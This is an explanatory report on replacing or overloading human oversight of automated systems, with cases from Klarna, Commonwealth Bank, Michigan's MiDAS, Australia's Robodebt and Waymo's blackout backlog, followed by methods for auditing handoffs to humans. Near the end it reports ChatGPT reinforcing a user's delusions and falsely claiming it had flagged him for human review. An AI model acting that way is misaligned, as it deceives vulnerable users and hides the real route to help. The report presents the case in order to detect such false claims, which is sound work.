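Klarna (2024), a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay later, announced on 27 February that its new AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit. Klarna had reduced human service, but customers could still choose a live agent. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024. He found that it recited help documents accurately and quickly passed him to human support, and he called it a filter in front of customer support.

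Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with its AI assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries fell 25%, and that customers now finished in under two minutes instead of 11. OpenAI's *Klarna* gives the same numbers, but OpenAI supplied the underlying model and appears to be repeating its customer's figures, so it is not an independent source.

The comparison with human agents is less favourable to the assistant than it looks, because the two handled different cases. Many customers were asking whether a payment had gone through, which a bot can answer at once, while a human agent may be handling several chats. Equal average satisfaction also doesn't show that the bot would do as well on a hard case. In an interview that Floyd March (2025) covers in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the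 AI often does better on basic tasks, but satisfaction with complex ones tends to be higher when a skilled person handles them. He also admitted that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good, so better help pages might have produced some of the same gains.

In February 2025, Siemiatkowski was still saying AI could already do every human job. In May, as Ivanova reports, he told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna began hiring freelance agents who choose their own hours, starting with two. A spokesperson said the company was still "very much" putting AI first and, apart from these freelancers, was not replacing people who left.

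Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the many headlines presenting this as a retreat were wrong. He said the assistant was handling 1.3 million errands a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people, and the new human agents would take over complex conversations that Klarna had been outsourcing. The assistant could also now answer harder questions, such as why Klarna had rejected a customer for a service. A customer who thinks the rejection is a mistake still needs someone who can reverse it.

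Klarna's comparisons of its assistant with human workers are hard to interpret. Its figures implied that one person would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month in 2024 and about 1,600 errands in 2025. An errand may take several conversations, or the assistant's work may have become harder. Without knowing how Klarna converts the assistant's work into a number of human workers, an outsider can't tell how much the assistant's workload grew.

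Some of the performance figures Klarna gave in 2025 may date from the assistant's launch. A Klarna spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive in May 2025 that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had cut repeat issues by 25% and had improved response times by 82%. The first two figures match the launch announcement, and the third matches the fall from 11 minutes to two reported there. If the two-thirds figure was current, people were still handling the same share of inquiries as 15 months earlier.

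*Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) reports that Klarna moved employees from its marketing, engineering and legal teams into customer service in September 2025. The article relays a Business Insider report based on three employees' accounts, and the number of employees moved is not publicly known. Klarna may have cut customer service too deeply, but it may also have been finding work for people it no longer needed elsewhere, since managers had first told these employees that their old roles were no longer a priority.

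By November, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna's customer service and operations costs still rose to $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier (CX Dive, 2025). In the first quarter of 2026 they were $55 million, up from $51 million (Klarna, 2026). These increases are consistent with the claimed savings, because Klarna's customer numbers were growing faster than its costs. The table shows the cost per customer, with earlier customer numbers estimated from Klarna's reported growth rates.

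| Quarter | Customer service and operations | Active customers | Cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | $42 million | about 86 million | 49 cents |
| First quarter 2025 | $51 million | about 98 million | 52 cents |
| Third quarter 2025 | $50 million | 114 million | 44 cents |
| First quarter 2026 | $55 million | 119 million | 46 cents |

Klarna's cost per customer fell by about a tenth in each year-on-year comparison. This is consistent with a lasting reduction in human work, even after Klarna started hiring agents again. It is weak evidence about the assistant's effect, because the figure includes operations other than customer service and companies often spend less per customer when they grow fast.

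Accounts also differ on who left. CX Dive's November article says Klarna laid off workers, and in it Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says the company lost service representatives with institutional knowledge. In an early 2026 podcast interview summarized by CX Dive, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had only stopped using some agents from outsourcing firms, and that those agents moved to other work. He had earlier described outsourced agents as having limited product knowledge and following rigid templates. If that is accurate, Klarna lost less expertise than Leggett suggests, but many customers who reached a person before 2024 reached someone with little freedom to make decisions.

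Klarna (2026) reported with its fourth-quarter results that its total headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. That figure doesn't measure cuts to outsourced customer service agents, who are not Klarna employees. The company could have halved its outsourced service staff without changing the figure, or kept them all while shrinking every other department.

In the podcast, Siemiatkowski called AI the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact a "VIP experience". He also said that Klarna should offer a person to everyone who wants one, which some lawmakers want to make a legal right. These two statements are compatible only if ordinary customers can reach a person without paying extra or searching for the option. Klarna now recruits some agents from its own customers, and Siemiatkowski said satisfaction with them was very high. Enthusiastic customers may well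 explain the product better than outsourced staff did. How well they can handle escalated cases depends on what Klarna lets them decide, such as whether to cancel a disputed charge.

### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced at the end of July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its inquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that the 45 jobs were half of a round of 90 cuts.

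Even if the bank's figure was right, it doesn't obviously justify the cut. A drop of 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people. Unless the calls were very long or the staff spent most of their time on other work, that drop would have freed far fewer than 45 people.

The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's workers, disputed the premise. *WIN*, the union's announcement of the outcome, says calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

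In August, the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. In its statement to Information Age for *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, the bank said its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were therefore not redundant. It did not mention call volumes or say that the bot performed badly. According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

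The Commission does not appear to have decided who was right. The Market Online reports that the bank admitted to the Commission that its assessment was flawed. But the union's announcement lists the next hearing for 25 August, so the bank backed down before it took place. The public record of the dispute is therefore mainly what the two sides said about each other.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose demand rose by 5,000 calls a week and the bot took 2,000 of them. Staff would still have 3,000 more calls a week than before. The bank could truthfully say that the bot had removed 2,000 calls, and the union could truthfully say that the phones were busier. The bank's mistake would then have been to count the calls the bot took over as a fall in the total amount of work.

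Fisher gives a more dramatic version, in which customers flooded the bank with unresolved problems and the bank rehired staff. Neither the bank in its statement nor the union in its announcement explained why calls rose. "Rehired" is also misleading, because the bank reversed its decision within weeks and let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to another role or leave with a payment. The bank still lost some experience, because those who left included Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's responses.

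The workers whose jobs were at risk could see that calls were rising, and they told their union, which challenged the bank's figures. If the bank had removed them before anyone checked, it would have lost some of the people best placed to notice the error. But the 45 jobs were a small part of its contact centre workforce, which Information Age puts at 2,400. None of the parties published what customers experienced, such as how long they waited or how many hung up.

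### Which cases get reported

In 2025, Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, reconsidered where to use voice AI after glitches, delays and prank orders, Fisher reports. It had put the technology in more than 500 drive-throughs. McDonald's had earlier ended a three-year trial of a similar system, during which, Ivanova writes, one customer got an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. These companies were automating a simpler job, taking orders, and neither account mentions job cuts. A customer notices a wrong order almost immediately, and an employee a few metres away can correct it. A customer disputing a loan payment may not notice an error as quickly or have an employee nearby to fix it.

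Of these cases, Klarna came closest to a lasting reduction. More than two years after the launch, it still described the assistant as the service for easy questions, and it planned to rely less on outsourced agents. But Klarna always kept people for part of the work and later decided that it needed better ones. Its experience supports automating simple inquiries when a human is available, but provides little evidence about what would happen if a company removed human agents entirely.

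News coverage probably makes these cuts look less successful than they are. A company that cuts staff without trouble has no reversal to announce, while a public apology to 45 workers gets international attention. ITPro cites a survey in which 55% of the UK technology leaders who had cut staff in favour of AI said they had acted too hastily. The rest, a large minority, seldom appear in articles about regret. The survey also asked managers to judge their own decisions, and a manager may regret a cut because of a skills shortage or be content with one that left customers unable to get help.

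Some of the wider evidence for a trend is weaker than it sounds. Fisher reports that the research firm Gartner predicts half of the businesses planning to cut service staff because of AI will abandon those plans by 2027. ITPro describes what seems to be the same research as a finding that half of companies already intended to abandon such plans. A forecast about companies planning cuts is much less informative than a count of those that have changed their minds.

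Companies' own figures are likely to err in the other direction. Klarna listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2025, and Leggett wonders how much of the claimed saving was about looking good to investors. Klarna was also shrinking its whole workforce while its customer numbers grew, so it is hard to separate the assistant's effect from that of other changes.

A company could separate them by making the option to reach a person prominent for a randomly chosen half of its customers and harder to find for the rest, then asking both groups a few weeks later whether their problems were solved. Neither Klarna's published figures nor the bank's include such a comparison. The test would leave some customers without easy access to help, so a company would have reason to keep it short and exclude urgent cases such as suspected fraud.

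## What official inquiries found when human checks were cut or overwhelmed

Companies choose which figures to publish about their own cuts to human checks. Courts and commissions of inquiry can describe a failure in much more detail because they can demand documents and question witnesses, but they rarely examine systems that worked. Two of the best-documented failures are government benefit systems from the 2010s, which used fixed rules rather than machine learning. In a more recent failure, the human helpers for a fleet of driverless taxis could not keep up with requests during a blackout.

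### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to charge people with fraud, and from October 2013 to August 2015 the system made findings automatically. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how this worked in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a suit that five people brought over the system.

When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS found that they had deliberately misled the agency. It made the same finding if they picked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

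The system usually issued these findings at night. It then demanded the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount. If the person did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. In 2014 her former employer told the agency that she left her job voluntarily, and an examiner opened a fraud case. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. Cahoo was no longer seeking benefits and admitted deleting some of the agency's notifications. Because she had not replied, a year later she had a fraud finding against her and owed $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

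A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to let the system only propose decisions, which an examiner would then review. Examiners would still have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system, which would have tilted the review towards its proposals. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences were harsh, though that hesitation may have protected some claimants.

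### What the reversal rates measure

After the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions, it reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had decided, and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator. The 93% error rate that critics often quote comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered that earlier review.

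According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but they should not have faced a fraud penalty.

The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't cleanly measure what the investigators contributed, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. If the computer sent investigators the more suspicious cases, their findings would have held up better even if they had added nothing. But the agency noted in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that the second group of cases included contact with the claimant. A conversation can bring out an innocent explanation, which would be a benefit of involving a person.

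It was also not always clear whether a person or the automated system had decided a case. Kristen Mendyk, another of the five, had three fraud findings that an agency witness attributed to a human examiner. The case log listed the final steps under "batch", the label for automatic processing, and they took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency's review counted cases like this as human decisions, it would have understated the difference a human investigator made.

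Investigators also applied many of the computer's own rules. Partway through reviewing the second group, the agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). By then it had checked 14,454 cases and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on spreading a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter, which made them appear to have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

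About 34 in every 100 cases in which staff had taken part were therefore reversed because of wage averaging, and about 13 for all other reasons combined. The investigators may have been reasonably good at judging individual cases, but their findings repeated the error in the rule they were told to use. Some of the 34 findings may have been correct, because the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week record, and many employers would not.

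People could appeal, but only about 7% of fraud cases were resolved that way (4,955, compared with 62,784 that had no appeal). *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News, 2017) reports that the agency eventually reversed 43,928 of the unappealed findings. Many people had learned of the accusation only after the 30-day deadline, sometimes when a tax refund failed to arrive, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. An official looking at the low appeal rate in 2014 might have wrongly concluded that most people accepted the findings.

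*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which Michigan's agency agreed to tie wages to particular weeks, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and wait for the outcome of an appeal before collecting. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

Compensation took longer. According to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, the state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that people could usually sue the state for money when its officers violated their constitutional rights. The legislature then set aside $20 million to settle that case, MIRS News reported in *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of the agency supervisors who had run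 the system, in the Cahoo litigation, because the procedures had not violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### How Robodebt turned irregular pay into debt

Australia made the same averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, its Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. By law, each fortnight's benefit depended on what the person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office often had only a yearly total.

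The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method in steps, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose Mia earns $1,200 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no earnings. To keep the sums simple, suppose her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight.

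1. The department gets Mia's income for the year from the tax office. Her 13 fortnights of work come to $15,600.
2. It divides this by the 26 fortnights in the year, which gives $600.
3. It compares the $600 with the $0 that she reported for each fortnight on benefits, and concludes that she may have under-reported her income.
4. It asks her to explain the difference.
5. If she doesn't give an explanation that the department accepts, it recalculates her benefit as if she had earned $600. Her benefit should then have been $250 lower in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a debt of $3,250.

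The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to $3,575. Mia actually owes nothing. Every figure the department holds is correct, but it has counted half of her pay in months when she earned nothing.

Averaging does no harm if someone earns the same amount all year. It would also have cleared Mia if her employer had reported that she worked only from July to December, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. People with irregular work were the most exposed to the error, and they are also more likely to need benefits. An expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry singled out students in an Austaxpolicy article, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

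### What officers had checked before

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax and benefit records, which was a sensible way to choose files for review. Officers reviewed about 20,000 a year, concentrating on those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained unexplained, require the employer to report what it had paid and when. Mia's employer would have reported that her pay stopped in December, and the officer would have closed the case.

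A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the Robodebt scheme and reported in 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the government planned to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. Officers had been reviewing 20,000 files a year, and at that rate the work would have taken more than 43 years. When the online system launched fully in September 2016, it sent out 20,000 letters a week. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of most cases.

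Recipients therefore had to find the evidence themselves. Mia would have had to prove what she earned in particular fortnights up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

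Many people never responded to the department's letters, some of which it had sent to old addresses. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% made contact. Some people who did log on confirmed that their annual income total was right, without any warning that the department would average it and raise a debt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

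People who did reach an employee often got little help. Witnesses told a Senate committee that staff could not explain how or why a debt had arisen, according to the excerpt from the committee's report in barnoldlaw (2022). In a manual version of the scheme that the department tested in 2015, staff handled the cases but still raised a debt from the tax data if the recipient did not reply. An employee who followed that rule would have given Mia the same $3,250 debt as the computer did. To avoid it, she needed an employee who was expected to ask her employer for the dates.

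### The warnings that went unheeded

The royal commission found that officials and ministers had received warnings throughout the scheme's life:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
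| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was lawful | Officials gave him a false explanation of the 2014 advice |
| Up to 2018 | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department corrected those people's debts and kept using averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm wrote in draft advice that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
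| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

Front-line employees had objected too. The Canberra Times reports that several public servants told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

The tribunal could set aside the debts of people who reached it. But the department treated each ruling as correcting a single case. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a person with an identical debt had little chance of learning that someone else had won.

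The Ombudsman's investigation may have made matters worse. In April 2017 he reported that, given the information available, he was satisfied the debts were accurate. Ministers and officials cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Nine years after the report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office and that another had misled a partner department while preparing the original proposal. It cleared four other people. An outside reviewer who depends on the operator for information can end up protecting a system from further scrutiny.

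The royal commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives figures of 220,439 reviews before that point and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths came after the problems were apparent. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further $1.751 billion in debts. It had also needed to hire many temporary staff to deal with inquiries because the online system meant to replace staff worked so badly.

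The Australian Public Service Commission later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct 97 times, as Wong (2024) reported in *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music*. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a process for managers to respond to feedback from front-line staff. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

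### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote helper to confirm what to do. That option was still available during the outage.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. They also sent so many requests for confirmation in a short time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo blamed the citywide gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage, which is plausible, since police were directing traffic by hand at major junctions. But more than 1,500 of its cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County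 Transportation Authority.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 60 helpers each clear two requests a minute, or 120 in total. On a normal day, cars send 60 requests a minute, so half of the helpers' time is free. During a power outage, cars send 200 requests a minute. The queue then grows by 80 a minute, and after ten minutes 800 cars are waiting. The next car to join will wait 800 ÷ 120, or nearly seven minutes, for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

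The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, the helpers shorten the queue by only 20 a minute and need another 40 minutes to clear it.

Staffing for average demand fails in a blackout because all the cars meet the same problem and need help at once. On an ordinary day, one car's trouble at a junction has little to do with another's. An operator could find this out beforehand with a load test, which sends the helpers a simulated surge of requests.

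Before Waymo had given its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays in such a backlog grow well beyond what a shortage of helpers would cause. Images from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so helpers might have needed to free particular cars first. In the invented queue, if these blockages raised the average time per request from 30 to 45 seconds, the helpers would clear only 80 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 1,200 cars would be waiting 15 minutes each.

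Sorting the requests by urgency can help a great deal. Suppose five of the 200 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking an emergency vehicle. If the helpers take requests in order of arrival, those five wait nearly seven minutes like the rest. Answering them first cuts their wait to almost nothing and adds only about 17 seconds to everyone else's. But the five are hard to identify, because a stationary car may not detect that an ambulance is stuck behind it.

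### What city officials learned

On 2 March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing on what had happened. Staff had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, and police, firefighters or other emergency workers dealt directly with at least two of them. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

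The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, who were best placed to tell the company which cars to move first. City officials said one response took almost an hour.

Waymo apologised and told the supervisors that it had adjusted its driving software, given hotline staff more training, and created a system for prioritising urgent problems. It would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote helpers it has for each car, or when it would be able to respond faster. Without those figures, the city cannot tell how large a surge the helpers could handle next time.

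The company's main technical remedy is to have its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It set up the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In the invented queue, cutting requests by 40%, from 200 to 120 a minute, would prevent a backlog. Doing this with staff alone would require 100 helpers instead of 60, and 70 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

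Regulation had moved more slowly by the time of the hearing. City officials said they expected Waymo to follow AB 1777, a California law on how driverless cars deal with emergency workers, and to keep its cars out of areas that those workers close off electronically. The supervisors also asked the company to help develop joint plans for major emergencies. Local agencies intend to use a federal grant for this planning. An earthquake could be harder to handle than the blackout because it might also cut the wireless links between the cars and the people who assist them remotely. Smith had raised that possibility but had not asked Waymo whether it has backup communications.

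### Silence as a reason to act or to stop

All three systems needed a rule for what to do when a person did not answer. The benefit systems in Michigan and Australia treated a claimant's silence as grounds for a debt, when they should have stopped and asked an official. In San Francisco, the cars stayed where they were when the helper did not answer, although many of them could probably have gone ahead.

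| Function of oversight | MiDAS | Robodebt | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a case | Absent from most findings, and limited by the same rules in the rest | Cut back when officers stopped checking with employers | Available but late |
| Learning about problems | Weak: the agency did not follow up letters that came back undelivered | Warnings arrived, but officials ignored or hid them | Worked, because the stalled cars were in plain sight |
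| Recourse for those affected | Many people learned of the finding after the deadline to appeal | The tribunal corrected single debts and left the rule alone | Emergency workers struggled to get an answer |
| Stopping or changing the system | Took nearly two years | Took more than four years and two court cases | Waymo paused the service during the blackout |

Waymo kept more of these functions than either benefit agency, and its failures were much shorter. This is partly because a stalled car is easy to notice, while a wrong debt can look like a success to the agency that collects it. Michigan's agency appeared to be getting much better at catching fraud. MIRS News, citing a legislative research office, reported that the state's fund for penalties and interest had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

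Whether the system acted or stopped, most of the immediate harm fell on people other than its operator. Claimants lost tax refunds and wages, while in San Francisco the harm fell on other road users and whoever was waiting for the ambulance. Smith argues that emergency workers in cities with driverless cars are in effect subsidising the companies that operate them.

Stopping would have been much safer if the cars had pulled over first. Smith contends that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably does not qualify as level 4, the industry category for cars that can reach safety without a person. Similarly, a benefits agency could hold unanswered cases for an official and collect nothing in the meantime. This would delay collecting some overpayments, but the agency could still recover them.

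Michigan put trained staff back in charge of fraud findings, while Waymo is reducing how often its cars request human help. Both changes can be right, because MiDAS decided too many cases without the human review they needed, and Waymo's cars seem to have sent too many unnecessary requests. But cars programmed to cross more decisively at junctions where the traffic lights are out may also fail to request help when they need it. For example, a car should not follow four-way-stop rules when a police officer is directing traffic by hand.

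## How to audit handoff and what the law requires

Inquiries took years to establish what had gone wrong in Michigan and Australia. An operator could find many of the same faults within weeks by auditing its own escalation path, because it can count returned letters and time a helper's reply without a court order. The audit has to cover the queue and the staff as well as the model.

### Following a case to the person who decides it

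An auditor can start with a few dozen past handoffs and trace each case to the person who decided it, recording who received the case, what that person had the authority to do, and how long each step took.

Suppose the bot in Leah Davidson's refund dispute had passed the case to an agent within four minutes, but the agent could approve refunds only up to $50, and a supervisor who could approve $319 didn't read it until two days later. The company would probably report a response time of four minutes, even though the case took two days to reach someone who could decide it.

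The sample should include cases that arrived at night and on public holidays, when there may be nobody to take them. The auditor should also trace what happens when staff report a fault in the bot. If support agents have noticed that it mishandles empty-box claims, the records should show which engineer or manager heard about it and what they changed.

### Planting cases with known answers

Past handoffs show how the process works once a case has been handed off. To learn whether the system hands off the right cases, the auditor can use seeded cases, which are invented cases with the correct handling decided in advance. Some should go to a person and some should not, because otherwise a system that handed off everything would get a perfect score. Pairs that differ in one detail work well, as in the AgentAbstain test. In one case, a customer requests a $40 refund and has a matching receipt,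 and in the other, the receipt is for a different order.

Before the test, two experienced employees should independently label whether each case needs a person. If they disagree, the operator has found a gap in its policy and should not count the case against the system.

Auditors should run test cases through the live service, because updating the prompt or software can change how often an agent asks for help. They should run a few while the queue is closed or the human helper doesn't respond, to see whether the system waits, stops or guesses.

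If the system correctly hands off all 300 seeded cases that need a person, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. A system that misses 1% of such cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting all 300 right. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out miss rates above 1%, but not lower ones.

The general rule is that the miss rate *p* is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *p*.

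| Tests with no misses | Miss rate still possible | Missed handoffs in 50,000 cases that need a person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the cases the system will receive. Three hundred rewordings of one refund dispute are closer to one test than to 300. If an operator fixes the system after a miss and runs the same cases again, a clean result shows only that the fix works on those cases. The operator needs new cases to estimate the miss rate.

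### Reporting errors by severity

A single error rate mixes mistakes of very different importance. The auditor should report missed and needless handoffs separately, and divide both by how much harm a wrong decision would do. These results are invented:

| Harm from a wrong decision | Missed handoffs | Needless handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as wrong opening hours | 6 of 100 | 10 of 200 |
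| Costly but reversible, such as a refused refund | 2 of 100 | 12 of 80 |
| Irreversible, such as a deleted account | 0 of 100 | 9 of 20 |

Overall, the system missed 8 of 300 handoffs, or 2.7%. It missed none of the 100 in the bottom row, but its true miss rate there could still be as high as 3%, which is far too high for deleted accounts. The operator would need about 3,000 tests without a miss to lower that limit to 0.1%. Writing a fixed rule that sends every deletion to a person may take less work, because an engineer can check the rule by reading the code. The rate of needless handoffs, 9 out of 20, is high but probably worth accepting for decisions that nobody can undo.

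### Sampling the cases the system kept

Seeded cases cover only problems the auditor thought of. To find other missed handoffs, the auditor also has to sample the cases the system kept, because missed handoffs never reach the staff and so don't appear among escalated cases.

Suppose a bot handles 10,000 cases in a month, hands off 1,000 and keeps 9,000. The auditor picks 300 of the kept cases at random and finds that 6 should have gone to a person. That is 2%, which suggests about 180 missed handoffs in the month. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 65 to 390.

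A random sample will include few of the cases that matter most. If 100 of the 9,000 kept cases involved closing an account, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The auditor could instead check all 100, plus 200 of the other 8,900. If the auditor finds 5 missed handoffs among the closures and 2 in the rest, the estimate for the month is 5 + (2 ÷ 200 × 8,900), or 94. Dividing 7 by 300 and multiplying by 9,000 would give 210, which is too high because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of closures than the full set of kept cases.

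When the AI doesn't hand off a case, the transcript alone may not be enough to judge it, for the same reason that containment rates mislead. The auditor should also ask some of the customers what happened.

### Testing the path under load

A load test could have shown Waymo that its helpers would fall behind in a blackout. The auditor should measure the average wait for the simulated cases and the wait for the slowest tenth, because some cases can wait half an hour even when the average is two minutes. The auditor should also record what the system does when nobody answers in time.

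Waiting times can stay short under load because staff are rushing. Auditors can detect this by planting cases with known errors and checking how many of the errors reviewers correct. Suppose reviewers correct 18 of 20 in a quiet hour but only 9 of 20 when three times as many cases arrive. If they answer within two minutes both times, an audit that measured only speed would miss the drop in accuracy.

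### Checking that a claimed handoff took place

A chatbot can tell a user that it has passed a case to a person when it has not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found a serious example in the full record of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT had been reinforcing Brooks's delusions and repeatedly told him, falsely, that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI because of his delusions and distress.

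The marketing blog Winsome Marketing quotes some of the wording, including a claim that the session was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It also reports that Brooks got generic replies about personalization settings when he contacted OpenAI's support team himself. If that account is right, the imaginary escalation path hid a real one, which didn't help him either.

An auditor can't catch a false claim of escalation by reading transcripts, because it looks exactly like a true one. A promise of human contact counts as an escalation under the definition in *SCOPE*, so a grader using that definition could have counted ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as escalations. The auditor has to compare what the bot told users with what the ticketing system recorded.

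Suppose a bot tells 500 customers in a month that a specialist will look at their case, but the records contain only 460 tickets, of which staff opened 430. The bot told the 40 customers without a ticket something false. The operator can prevent this by letting the bot announce a handoff only after the ticketing system returns a reference number. The 30 unopened tickets were real handoffs, and to get them read the operator needs more staff or better sorting.

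Offers to connect someone to a person need the same check. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) reports that after hackers emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account, the company's automated assistant offered to connect her to a person. When she typed "Yes", it repeated the offer. It did this four times and never connected her.

### Testing the reviewers

Once a case reaches a person, the simplest thing to measure is how long they take to decide it. A very short time can mean the reviewer has not read the file, as when someone decides a 20-page benefits case in 15 seconds.

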